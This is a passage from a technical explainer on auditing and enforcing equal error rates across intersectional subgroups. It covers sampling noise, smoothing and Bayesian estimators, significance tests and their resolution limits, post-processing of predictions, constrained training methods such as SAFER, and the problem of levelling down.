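The normal approximation is a little rough with 25 positives, because a TPR cannot exceed 1. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.364, so the expected gap is about 0.37 either way. Going from 4 cells to 64 quadruples the standard error of each rate, and having more cells also makes extreme rates more likely. A gap of 37 points among 64 cells of this size is therefore not unusual by chance alone.

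Even when real differences exist between subgroups, noise tends to exaggerate the largest gap, because the highest observed rate is usually an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate.

The standard error also assumes the cases are independent. In the National Physical Laboratory's face-search test, each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, so 600 searches for 60 women carry less information than searches for 600 different women would.

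### Smoothing and dropped cells

The result that splitting cannot shrink the largest gap holds exactly for raw sample rates, noise included. It can fail once an auditor adjusts the rates, for instance by smoothing them. Here each group receives one invented success and one invented failure:

| | Raw rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two cells | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 10 of 12 (0.83) |
| Each of two other cells | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 2 of 12 (0.17) |
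| Largest gap among the four cells | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| First two cells merged | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 19 of 22 (0.86) |
| Other two cells merged | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 3 of 22 (0.14) |
| Gap between the merged groups | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Splitting the merged groups lowers the smoothed gap from 0.73 to 0.67, because adding two invented cases changes the rate in a group of 10 more than in a group of 20. An auditor can avoid this discrepancy by smoothing only the cells and adding their smoothed counts. Each merged group then has a rate of 20/24 or 4/24, and the gap is 0.67 at both levels.

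Dropping small cells also breaks the guarantee, as leaving out Black women did in the hiring example.

### Estimating the size of the gap

Morina and colleagues compared three ways to estimate $\epsilon$, the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. They described the methods for base rates, but the same methods work for any rate. For a TPR, suppose a cell has $n$ positives and the classifier correctly identifies $t$ of them.

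- The smoothed estimator replaces $t/n$ with $(t+\alpha)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers of invented successes and failures. It then takes the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest.
- The bootstrap draws many new datasets of the same size from the original one, with replacement. The final estimate is the average of the smoothed estimates from these datasets, and their spread gives a confidence interval.
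- The Bayesian estimator starts from a prior distribution for each cell's rate, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, which the data turn into $\text{Beta}(\alpha+t,\ \beta+n-t)$. A program draws a rate for every cell from these distributions, computes $\epsilon$, and repeats. The average is the estimate, and the spread gives a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

They tested all three on simulated data with six cells, one of which held 5% of the people. The true rates ranged from 5% to 95%, so $\epsilon$ was $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. All three estimators approached that value as the dataset grew to 2,500 people. The Bayesian one had the lowest mean squared error at every size. In small datasets the bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing, because a resample can miss a tiny cell. For example, about 14% of resamples would contain nobody from a cell of two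 people, and the invented cases added by smoothing would then determine that cell's rate alone.

The true gap in the experiment was too large to show what happens when there is none. The bootstrap and Bayesian estimators both add more noise to what is already in the sample. In the example with 64 cells, a resampled TPR has a standard deviation of about 0.11 instead of 0.08. The largest gap then averages nearly 0.5 over the resamples, compared with about 0.37 in the original sample and zero in the population. The intervals don't solve this problem. Some cell almost always has a higher rate than another, so an interval for the largest gap will hardly ever include zero.

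Ratios are also sensitive to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ when a rate is near zero. Suppose one cell has no false positives among 50 negatives and another has an FPR of 10%. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the first cell's estimated FPR is 1.9% and $\epsilon$ is 1.6. With $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, the estimate is 0.02% and $\epsilon$ is 6.2. An auditor could report either value of $\epsilon$ from the same data, so a ratio for a rare error means little without the smoothing values.

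#### Borrowing information from related groups

The estimators above treat every cell separately. Foulds and colleagues instead used models in which data about women, for instance, also inform the estimate for Black women. One of their models is a logistic regression on the protected attributes, which gives each attribute a separate effect on the log-odds of a positive prediction. Their preferred version, a hierarchical logistic regression, lets each cell depart from that pattern:

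$$\ln\frac{r_g}{1-r_g}\ \sim\ \text{Normal}\big(c+\beta_1 s_1+\dots+\beta_p s_p,\ \sigma\big).$$

Here $r_g$ is the cell's rate, the $s$ terms encode its attributes, and $\sigma$, which the model estimates from the data, is the typical departure from the rate those attributes would predict separately. A cell with plenty of data keeps roughly its observed rate, while a sparse cell's estimate moves towards that prediction.

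To see how well this works with little data, they estimated $\epsilon$ for shares of positive predictions from 1% of each dataset and compared the results with estimates from all of it. The average errors were:

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed rates | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |

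The benchmark was the median of the full-data estimates from all the models, so it was not an independent measure of the truth. A more complicated model did not always reduce the error. With a Bayesian neural network, the error on the Adult dataset was 2.21, which was worse than with raw rates.

A separate test used invented outcomes, so the true gap was known. Averaging each cell's rate over the simulated draws before computing the gap gave the best results. This avoids most of the second round of noise. The median of the gaps from the separate draws was sometimes far from the true gap.

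This approach discounts most heavily the pattern an intersectional audit is meant to detect. Suppose the attributes taken separately predict a TPR of 80% for a cell, but the classifier finds only 4 of its 10 positives. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the model's estimate is roughly 74%. If the classifier found 200 of 500 positives, the estimate would be about 44%. Pulling the small cell towards 80% is reasonable if large departures are rare, but it will make a classifier that fails only one small subgroup look much better than it is.

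### Comparing the spread with chance

The variance ratio of Filippi and colleagues does not require an accurate estimate for each cell. If every group at some level has the same true rate $p$ and contains $N$ people, chance alone produces a variance of $p(1-p)/N$ in the observed rates. The ratio divides the observed variance by this amount, so a value near 1 is consistent with equal rates. For TPRs, $N$ would be the number of positives in each group.

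In their simulation with 1,024 cells, one hundred cells had a success rate below 50% and another hundred a rate above 50% by the same amount. With samples of 100 people from each cell, the ratios were:

| Departure from 50% | Cells | Groups fixing five attributes | Groups fixing one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 points | 1.74 | 9.24 | 25.1 |
| 20 points | 4.19 | 35.8 | 103 |
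| 30 points | 7.97 | 77.0 | 223 |
| 40 points | 13.3 | 136 | 397 |

This check is sensitive because it pools evidence across cells. An affected cell with a departure of 10 points is only two standard errors from 50%, too close to pick out reliably among 1,024 cells. But a ratio of 1.74 is well outside what chance would produce with so many cells, so it shows that some cells differ, though not which ones.

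The ratio rises for coarser groups because the benchmark falls faster than the real differences do. If $V$ is the variance of the true rates at some level, the expected ratio is approximately

$$1+\frac{V N}{p(1-p)} .$$

For a departure of 40 points, $V$ falls sixteenfold, from 0.031 among the cells to about 0.0019 among single-attribute groups, while $N$ rises 512-fold, from 100 to 51,200.

This depends on which cells the simulation altered. Filippi and colleagues do not specify them, but their ratios match those produced by listing the cells in binary order, lowering the first hundred rates and raising the last hundred. All the disadvantaged cells then share the same values on three attributes. On each of those attributes, one group has a success rate of about 42% and the other about 58%. If the altered cells had been scattered at random, most of the differences would have cancelled out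 in larger groups, and the ratio would have fallen from about 13 to about 7. A ratio that rises as groups merge therefore suggests that the disadvantage partly follows single attributes.

The method needs the same number of people from every cell. In the version of Adult used, which had four binary attributes, the smallest cell had 228 people, so it was possible to draw 100 from each. That wouldn't work for the five-person cell that Foulds and colleagues found.

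### Testing each subgroup

An auditor who wants to know which subgroups the classifier treats worse has to test them individually. Himmelreich and colleagues proposed two tests of whether every group's accuracy $m$ reaches some minimum $c$. For a group of $n$ people, both use the interval

$$m\pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} .$$

The "optimist" presumes the classifier is fair unless the top of some group's interval is below the required minimum, $c$. The "pessimist" presumes it is unfair unless the bottom of every group's interval is above $c$. For example, suppose $c$ is a minimum true positive rate and the classifier finds 20 of a group's 25 positives. The interval runs from 67% to 93%, so for this group the optimist would accept any $c$ up to 93%, and the pessimist only a $c$ below 67%.

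These tests check whether predictions are good enough for each group, which is a different standard from equal opportunity. A classifier with TPRs of 99% for one group and 75% for another could pass both tests if the required minimum were 70%.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether collecting more data raises or lowers their scores. Using 18 public datasets, they trained models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the data from the subgroup that determined the score. Both scores tended to rise with more data. For the pessimist's score, this is partly automatic because more data narrows the intervals. The rise in the optimist's score is more informative because narrower intervals lower that score. The researchers had worried that the optimist's score would tempt companies to leave small groups unmeasured, but in these datasets better predictions generally outweighed the effect of narrower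 intervals.

In the same experiments, the optimist's score on German credit data was 94% and the pessimist's was 12%. The first was determined by a group of 492 people and the second by a group of two. In another dataset, the lower bound for a single person was −11%, which is impossible for an accuracy. The formula can also make the interval too narrow. If the classifier is right about a group's only member, then $m=1$, the interval has no width, and the group passes even the pessimist's test.

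#### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, designed a test that avoids those false certainties. It compares each subgroup with everyone else. For equal opportunity, it uses four counts: the positives whom the classifier finds and misses, inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four are at least 30, it uses the standard (Wald) interval for a difference between two rates:

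$$r_g-r_{-g}\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g}+\frac{r_{-g}(1-r_{-g})}{n_{-g}}} .$$

Here $r_g$ and $r_{-g}$ are the TPRs inside and outside the subgroup, and $n_g$ and $n_{-g}$ are the numbers of positives. If any count, including the number of misses, is below 30, the test switches to a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. Either way, it reports a violation if the 95% interval excludes zero. At a TPR of 80%, a subgroup needs 150 positives to have 30 misses, so the test would use the Bayesian interval for most intersectional cells.

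The choice of interval matters most in tiny groups. These are the intervals they computed on Adult for the difference in the share predicted to have a high income:

| Subgroup | People | Standard interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
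| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The classifier gave the same prediction for both girls in the group, so the standard interval has zero width, which makes the estimate look precise even though it is based on only two people. The bootstrap gave the same misleading interval, because resampling two identical predictions always produces identical predictions.

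Ferrara and colleagues also compared the test with the common practice of flagging any difference above 10 points, using 20 random splits of Adult and of COMPAS. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the difference exceeded 10 points in about half of the splits but was never significant under the test. For one large Adult group, the difference stayed below 10 points but was significant. Because a significant difference can be small, someone still has to judge whether it matters.

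Some groups are too small for the test to detect any disadvantage. When a classifier gives a negative prediction to 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, for the test to detect a disadvantage. When 50% of people get a negative prediction, nine negative predictions in a group of ten are enough. Likewise, if the overall TPR is 80%, a group with ten positives must have a TPR of 50% or less for the test to flag it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest disparity that a test can detect at a given group size the resolution limit of fairness.

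Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk. If a classifier treats 64 cells identically and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about three will look significant by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 96% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so testing more subgroups means requiring stronger evidence for each. With 64 cells, the observed rate in a cell with 25 positives would have to differ from the true rate by about 27 points, instead of 16, to count as significant.

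#### Counting only the significant part of a gap

The score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages the "significant excess" over all subgroups, which is more useful for comparing two classifiers than a test's yes or no. A subgroup's excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for its gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a subgroup's TPR is 15 points below everyone else's, with an interval from 5 to 25 points, its excess is 5 points.

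The paper reports how many subgroups had a significant TPR difference under a classifier with no fairness constraint. These counts use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged subgroups, but the scores use uncorrected intervals.

| Dataset | Subgroups with a TPR | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 27 |
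| German credit | 31 | 0.3 |

The figures are averages over ten random splits. The subgroups include single-attribute groups as well as their intersections, so the same disparity can be counted many times. The German credit result is weak evidence of fairness because the test set had only 500 people.

A controlled experiment in the same paper shows how sample size affects the detection of gaps. Its invented population has one large reference group with a TPR of 85% and many small cells, some with a true TPR of 70%. A closely related test detected the 15-point gap in 9% of cases when a cell had about 5 positives, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In another run of the experiment, the test also flagged 7% of the cells with no gap. Whether the test flags a cell with five positives is therefore almost no evidence of whether that cell has a gap.

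Like smoothing, this score can make gaps look smaller when groups are split more finely. Suppose a group has 400 positives and a TPR of 70%, compared with 80% in a very large remainder. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the excess is 5.5 points. If the group is split into 16 equal cells with the same TPR, each cell has 25 positives and a margin of about 18 points, so every cell's excess is zero. Keeping the original group on the list, as the paper's experiments do, preserves its excess, but averaging that excess with 16 zeros gives a much smaller figure.

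### Subgroups too small to test

One objection to all these tests is that they leave the smallest groups unprotected. If a regulator acts only on statistically significant gaps, a group with 25 positives can have a TPR up to 16 points below 80% before the regulator acts, whereas a group with 1,000 positives can be only 2.5 points below. Small groups would in effect get a lower standard of protection, which was also the complaint against weighting gaps by group size.

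Himmelreich and colleagues answer that their tests hold every group to the same minimum and depend on how many people the auditor has measured, not on the group's share of the population. With enough data on a minority, a significance test will therefore expose a gap that a size-weighted limit could allow indefinitely. Until somebody gathers that data, though, nobody can use the optimist's test to enforce the minimum for a small group.

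Reversing the burden of proof would protect small groups better. Under the pessimist's test, a cell with an observed TPR of 80% needs at least 44 positives to pass a minimum of 70%, which gives an organisation a reason to collect more positive cases. However, the organisation may be unable to use a perfectly fair classifier because too few people from some group have applied. That restriction seems acceptable for a system that detains people but excessive for one that recommends films.

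How much more data an auditor needs depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a subgroup's TPR is 70% when the comparison rate is known to be 85%, the auditor needs about 73 positives from that subgroup. For 75% against 80%, the auditor needs about 590. If only a tenth of the subgroup are positive, that means about 5,900 people, which is more than some subgroups contain.

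For such cases, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the subgroup as unresolved rather than fair. Auditors should publish the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest gap they could have detected. They can also merge the subgroup with similar ones, though averaging may hide its disadvantage. Another option is to look at evidence that doesn't depend on sample size, such as the features the classifier uses and the organisation's documented practices.

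People may also want to know how a small group was treated in the past, which is a separate question from whether a gap is statistically significant. If a lender wrongly refused all five creditworthy applicants from a subgroup last year, that may be too little data to establish how it would treat the next hundred. But if the records cover every applicant, the subgroup's TPR that year was zero, with no sampling error.

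## Enforcing equal error rates on finer groups, and what it costs

Once an auditor has good evidence of a gap in error rates, an organisation has two main ways to close it. It can adjust its existing classifier's output separately for each group, or train a new classifier that keeps the gap small. Either way, the classifier usually makes more mistakes overall, and how many more depends on how finely the organisation splits the groups.

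### Adjusting the predictions of a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the classifier but changing how the organisation uses its predictions. Suppose a lender's classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in group A, and a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% in group B. For each group, the lender can follow the predictions, reverse them all, approve everyone or refuse everyone. On a plot of TPR against FPR, these four options for group A are the points (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The lender can also pick one of the options at random for each applicant, which lets it reach any point in the parallelogram with these corners.

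Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both parallelograms. Here group B's parallelogram is entirely inside group A's. If the lender keeps following the classifier for group B, it has to bring group A to an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60% as well. It can do this by approving, at random, 5/7 of the group A applicants whom the classifier approved and 1/7 of those whom it rejected:

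$$0.1\times\tfrac57+0.9\times\tfrac17=0.2,\qquad 0.8\times\tfrac57+0.2\times\tfrac17=0.6 .$$

The lender now makes more mistakes of both kinds in group A, and nobody in group B gains.

Equal opportunity leaves the lender more choice, because only the TPRs have to match. The lender could approve half of the group B applicants whom the classifier rejected, which raises their TPR to 80% and their FPR to 60%. Or it could refuse a quarter of the group A applicants whom the classifier approved, which lowers their TPR to 60%. Which option is cheaper depends on the group sizes and on how much a default costs compared with a missed good loan.

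In general, the lender chooses two probabilities for each group, one for approving people with a positive prediction and one for approving people with a negative prediction. Each group's TPR and FPR and the expected cost of mistakes are all linear in these probabilities, so the lender can find the best choice by solving a linear programme, which computers do quickly. The programme has four unknowns for two groups and 2,048 for 1,024 cells.

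### Thresholds, ROC curves and the worst-predicted group

A score gives the lender more options than a yes-or-no prediction. Each group has an ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a threshold for each group so that all groups have the same TPR. If the curves have no jumps, the lender can do this without randomising decisions.

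Equalised odds is harder, because the groups must also have the same FPR, and their curves may meet only at the corners where the lender approves everybody or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solved this with two thresholds per group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by a weighted coin toss in between. Changing the coin's weighting moves the group along the straight line between two points on its curve. The group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and its curve, as well as points above the curve where a straight line bridges a dent.

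A point is open to all groups only if it is on or below every group's curve. At a given FPR $f$, the highest TPR that all groups can share is therefore

$$\min_g \mathrm{ROC}_g(f),$$

where $\mathrm{ROC}_g(f)$ is the height of group $g$'s curve after bridging any dents. The group with the lowest curve sets the standard, and the lender has to discard the extra accuracy that its score provides in the other groups.

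In their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues worked out what each criterion would cost a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers at the threshold avoid default. They compared four rules with the most profitable one, which sets a separate threshold for each of four racial groups and has no fairness constraint:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
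| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender over twice as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best among white people, and of the two criteria, only equal opportunity let the lender use that accuracy. Equalised odds also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get loans. The percentages do not estimate a real lender's losses. "Default" here meant missing payments on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan. Hardt and his co-authors chose this definition partly because it made the difference between the criteria easier to see.

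They also proved that adjusting the best possible score in this way gives the best possible classifier under either criterion, and that adjusting a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal classifier. But the best classifier under a constraint may still be poor. They recommended adjustment only when an organisation can no longer improve its features or collect more data.

### Splitting can raise the cost or lower it

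Splitting groups adds constraints, which tends to reduce predictive performance. It may also let the organisation treat the new subgroups differently, which tends to improve performance.

Here is a case where the cost rises. A lender knows only the sex and race of its 400 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default | Decision with the fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 80 | 20 | approve all |
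| White men | 80 | 20 | approve all |
| White women | 40 | 60 | refuse all |
| Black men | 40 | 60 | refuse all |

These decisions produce 120 mistakes. They also satisfy equalised odds for sex and for race, since women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all have a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 25%. Within each cell, though, the TPR is either 100% or zero. The lender cannot tell repayers from defaulters within a cell, so to equalise the TPR it has to approve the same share of every cell. Its best option is to approve everyone, which produces 160 mistakes.

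In the opposite case, splitting removes all the mistakes. Suppose a score separates repayers from defaulters perfectly within each cell but uses a different part of the scale for white women:

| | Defaulters' score | Repayers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4 | 5 |
| White women | 8 | 9 |
| Black men | 4 | 5 |
| White men | 4 | 5 |

Each cell has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. If the lender must equalise the TPR by sex and may vary its threshold only by sex, it does best to approve everyone with a score of 5 or more, including 100 white women who will default. If it must equalise the TPR by cell and may set a threshold for each cell, it can set the threshold for white women at 9 and make no mistakes.

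The second case depends on the coarser rule forbidding the lender to use race. If the lender can use both attributes under either rule, splitting the groups can only raise the cost or leave it unchanged. Any classifier with equal rates in every cell also has equal rates in the larger groups, so the best classifier under the finer rule was already available under the coarser one.

Under equalised odds, one small cell where the score predicts poorly can force the lender to make many wrong decisions about everyone else. Suppose a score is perfect for 990 people and useless for a cell of ten, and half of each group repay. In the cell of ten, TPR and FPR are equal whatever the lender does, so equalised odds requires them to be equal for everyone. The lender then gets 500 of its 1,000 decisions wrong. Under equal opportunity, it can approve all ten people in the small cell, decide correctly for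 everyone else and make only five mistakes. Few regulators would insist on exactly equalised odds here, but even a rule that allowed gaps of a few percentage points would force the lender to ignore most of the information in the score.

### When every set of features is its own group

Suppose we split the groups further, until each one contains everyone with exactly the same features $x$. The groups are then as fine as the classifier's information.

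1. A classifier that sees only $x$ must treat everyone in the group alike, apart from coin tosses. It approves them all with the same probability $s(x)$, whether or not they will repay.
2. If some people in the group will repay and others will default, the TPR and the FPR both exist, and both equal $s(x)$.
3. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group, so $s(x)$ must be the same number for all $x$.
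4. The classifier therefore approves everyone with the same probability and ignores their features.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,x\}=s(x)=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,x\}.$$

If half of all applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 5% chance, a lender that approves only the first half makes mistakes about 5% of the time. If it approves both halves at the same rate, it makes mistakes half of the time.

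This result does not apply if the features predict the outcome perfectly, because each group then contains only repayers or only defaulters. The lender can approve the groups of repayers and refuse the others, so every defined TPR is 100% and every defined FPR is zero. Under equalised odds, a single group with both repayers and defaulters rules out this policy. Its TPR equals its FPR, so all the other TPRs and FPRs must equal that same number. Equal opportunity is less restrictive, because a group made up entirely of defaulters has no TPR and the lender can still refuse it.

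Calibration has no such limit, since a score equal to each group's true chance of repaying is calibrated however finely anyone splits the population.

Splitting groups by protected attributes alone rarely leads to this extreme. Among Black women over 40, a lender can still use income and debts to tell likely repayers from likely defaulters. The loss becomes severe as the attributes that define the groups come to include most of the useful information.

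The problem can go unnoticed in a dataset where no two people share the same features. Each group then has one member and one known outcome, so a classifier that memorises the outcomes satisfies equalised odds on those data without being able to predict anything about new applicants. Kearns and colleagues note that an earlier definition of fairness between individuals amounts to equal FPRs across one-person groups, where the only randomness comes from the classifier itself. Meeting that definition required assumptions about how outcomes depend on features.

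### Correcting a classifier cell by cell

Morina and colleagues extended Hardt, Price and Srebro's adjustment to intersectional subgroups. They also relaxed the requirement that rates be exactly equal, and instead limited $\epsilon$, the log of the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. Each subgroup has a threshold and two probabilities, one for keeping a positive prediction and one for changing a negative prediction to positive.

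They tried it on the Adult census data, with cells defined by age, gender and race. The original classifier had an $\epsilon$ of 8.14 for the FPR. They set a limit of 2.15 for both TPR and FPR, which still lets the highest rate be 8.6 times the lowest. These were the results, in per cent:

| Method | TPR | FPR | Error rate | Error rate on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best thresholds, no fairness limit | 54.8 | 4.3 | 14.12 | 14.65 |
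| Random changes to existing predictions | 54.3 | 4.3 | 14.23 | 14.70 |
| New thresholds without randomness | 60.0 | 7.6 | 15.40 | 15.78 |
| Thresholds and random changes chosen together | 53.8 | 4.0 | 14.17 | 14.64 |

Thresholds alone can only move a cell along its ROC curve. Meeting the limit without randomness raised the error rate by more than a percentage point, while meeting it with randomness barely raised the error rate. This difference matters because, as Morina and colleagues point out, randomness may be unacceptable or unlawful in settings such as courts, where two people with identical records could receive different decisions.

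Performance fell only slightly, partly because the limit was loose and the changes affected few people. In several cells of women, the linear programme turned between 1% and 9% of negative predictions into positive ones, probably because those cells had almost no false positives and adding a few brought the ratio down sharply. In one small cell it reversed every positive prediction, because the original classifier had been wrong there more often than right. With so few people in the cell, that error rate may have been due to chance. The 95% intervals for $\epsilon$ after the correction contained the limit, so the true values could be above it.

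Adjusting predictions by cell also requires knowing each applicant's protected attributes when making the decision, which privacy rules or missing data may prevent. Training methods can avoid this requirement by using the attributes only to build the classifier.

### Training as a game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers under a limit on their size-weighted FPR gap for a huge family of groups. They set the problem up as a game with two players, both computer programs:

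1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the limit, the auditor adds a penalty for that group.
3. The learner picks a new classifier in response to the average of all the penalties so far.
4. The auditor examines the average of all the classifiers so far, and the game continues.

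The result is a random mixture of the learner's choices. If both players could solve their tasks exactly, a slower version of the game would come close to the best mixture in a polynomial number of rounds. Auditing is computationally hard, so in general they can't, and the experiments used linear regression for both players.

On the American communities data, closing every gap that the auditor could find raised the error rate from about 12% to about 21%. Always predicting "low crime" gives an error rate of 30%, so closing the gaps halved the classifier's advantage over a constant guess. Kearns and colleagues measured these error rates on the training data and treated those communities as the whole population, so the results do not show how well the balance would hold elsewhere.

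### Choosing which constraints to impose

The 2020 paper that generalised the splitting theorem to quasiconvex tests also describes the best classifier under constraints on any mixture of overlapping groups. In each cell, this classifier chooses randomly between at most two simpler classifiers, which resembles the pair of thresholds above. The paper's "plug-in" method for building it estimates each person's chance of a positive outcome, then sets a cut-off that depends on the groups the person belongs to. The method repeatedly raises the penalty on any constraint the classifier still violates.

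They constructed an example to show that constraints on cells can cost more than constraints on single attributes. It concerns demographic parity, which is not an error-rate criterion. There are three binary attributes, eight equally large cells, and base rates that rise with the number of attributes for which a person has the favourable value:

| Favourable values | Cells | Base rate | Share selected, parity by single attribute | Share selected, parity by cell |
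|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |

The error rate is 0.100 with parity by single attribute and 0.148 with parity by cell. Both figures assume perfect knowledge of who is positive, so the errors come entirely from the parity requirement. A perfect predictor would satisfy equal opportunity here without any errors. Balancing each attribute separately can, oddly, select a larger share of the cell with the fewest positives than of the cell with the most. In this example, the cell with the fewest positives has the largest share selected, and only three cells have a smaller share selected than the cell with the most positives.

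In the equal opportunity experiments on a sample of about 2,000 people from the Adult dataset, the plug-in method did not carry over to new data, but a version that retrained a weighted classifier did.

Němeček and colleagues instead used the exact solver with which they had searched for unfair groups. Their method adds constraints as it runs rather than listing them all in advance. Whenever the solver finds a promising classifier, a second search looks for a group for which it breaks the limit. If the search finds one, the method adds a constraint for that group and the solver continues.

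They trained linear classifiers on five tasks from a 2018 census survey of California, with 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing in each. One task had 56 million possible groups, but the method never needed more than 47 constraints on any task. Accuracy fell modestly, and in some tasks hardly at all. On new data, the weighted FPR gap was usually less than 1.5 times the limit. On one of the tasks, Kearns and colleagues' game produced a less accurate classifier that exceeded the limit even on the training data.

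The small loss in accuracy depends on the solver and on weighting each subgroup's error-rate gap by the subgroup's size. Most tasks limited the weighted gap to 0.01, which leaves the smallest subgroups unprotected.

### Leaving uncertain gaps alone

Removing the size weights makes noise a problem again. If every cell has a true TPR of 80% but only 25 positives in the training data, the observed rates have a standard error of eight percentage points. An organisation that shifts each cell's threshold until every observed rate is 80% would make the true rates differ by about eight percentage points.

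*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduced the significant-excess score together with the Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer (SAFER), a training method designed to avoid this. SAFER adds a penalty for gaps to the usual training objective, but the penalty is close to zero for a subgroup until its gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. To check this, SAFER computes how much better separate TPRs for the subgroup and everyone else fit the data than a single shared TPR. It holds the cut-off for significance fixed at each training step, so training cannot lower the penalty by making the estimates noisier. It also applies a small extra penalty to every gap, because the main penalty fades as gaps approach the cut-off.

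The penalty also has to reflect decisions, not just predicted probabilities. If a model gives every positive in one subgroup a 51% chance and every positive in another a 49% chance, the average probabilities differ by only two points, but at a threshold of 50% the TPRs differ by 100 points. SAFER replaces each probability with a steep S-shaped function that is near 1 above the threshold and near 0 below it.

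The paper compared SAFER with a plain penalty on the squares of all the gaps, among other methods. For each method it chose the setting with the lowest log-loss (a measure that punishes confident mistakes) among those that at least halved the significant-excess score for TPR:

| Log-loss, lower is better | Adult | COMPAS | German credit | Taiwan credit | Census health coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
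| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Plain penalty | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.522 |

SAFER did better on all five, though the difference on German credit was within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER, because the measure ignores uncertain gaps, as SAFER's training does. A test on German credit gives more direct support for ignoring such gaps. That dataset has almost no significant gaps. With a strong penalty, SAFER kept the log-loss at about 0.53. Without the significance cut-off, the log-loss rose to 0.69, no better than predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

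Like any rule based on statistical significance, SAFER does little about a real gap in a small subgroup when there is too little data to confirm it, as the paper acknowledges.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worst-off group does better or because the best-off group does worse. Philosophers call the second case "levelling down" when it benefits nobody. The lender who randomly refused creditworthy people in group A was levelling down.

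Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, argue that common measures of intersectional fairness reward leveling down. In their example, one classifier's TPRs range from 50% to 60% across groups, and another's range from 65% to 95%. Both the difference and the ratio favour the first, although the second has a higher TPR for every group. With FPRs, the ratio can improve even if every group does worse. Adding ten points to FPRs of 1% and 4% gives 11% and 14%, which reduces the ratio from 4 to about 1.3.

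Levelling down is also easy to miss when there are many cells, because most people belong to neither the best-off cell nor the worst-off one. An organisation can harm people in both cells while its overall accuracy barely changes.

Maheshwari and colleagues' alternative takes the worst-off group's own rate into account. If $w$ is the lowest TPR and $b$ the highest, the measure is

$$\alpha\,(1-w)+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{1-b}{1-w}\right),$$

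where a higher value is worse and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term is the share of positives that the classifier misses in the worst-off group. The second depends on how much smaller that share is in the best-off group. The published formula lacks the "1 −" before the fraction, but their worked example needs it. So does their theorem that a limit met by the cells also holds for larger groups.

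Of the two classifiers above, the second scores better only if $\alpha$ is greater than about 0.81. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest 0.75 where mistakes hurt some groups more than others or where data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable. Even with this emphasis on the worst-off, the first classifier scores better, although it is worse for everybody. Maheshwari and colleagues also say that $\alpha=0$ ranks classifiers in the same order as the ratio form, but this is not always true. TPRs of 90% and 99% have a smaller ratio than 50% and 60%, but they score worse at $\alpha=0$ because one group's miss rate is ten times the other's.

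In tests of popular training methods on several datasets, none improved consistently on a classifier trained without a fairness constraint. Many of the apparent gains under older measures came from worsening performance for the best-off group, or for both the best-off and worst-off groups.

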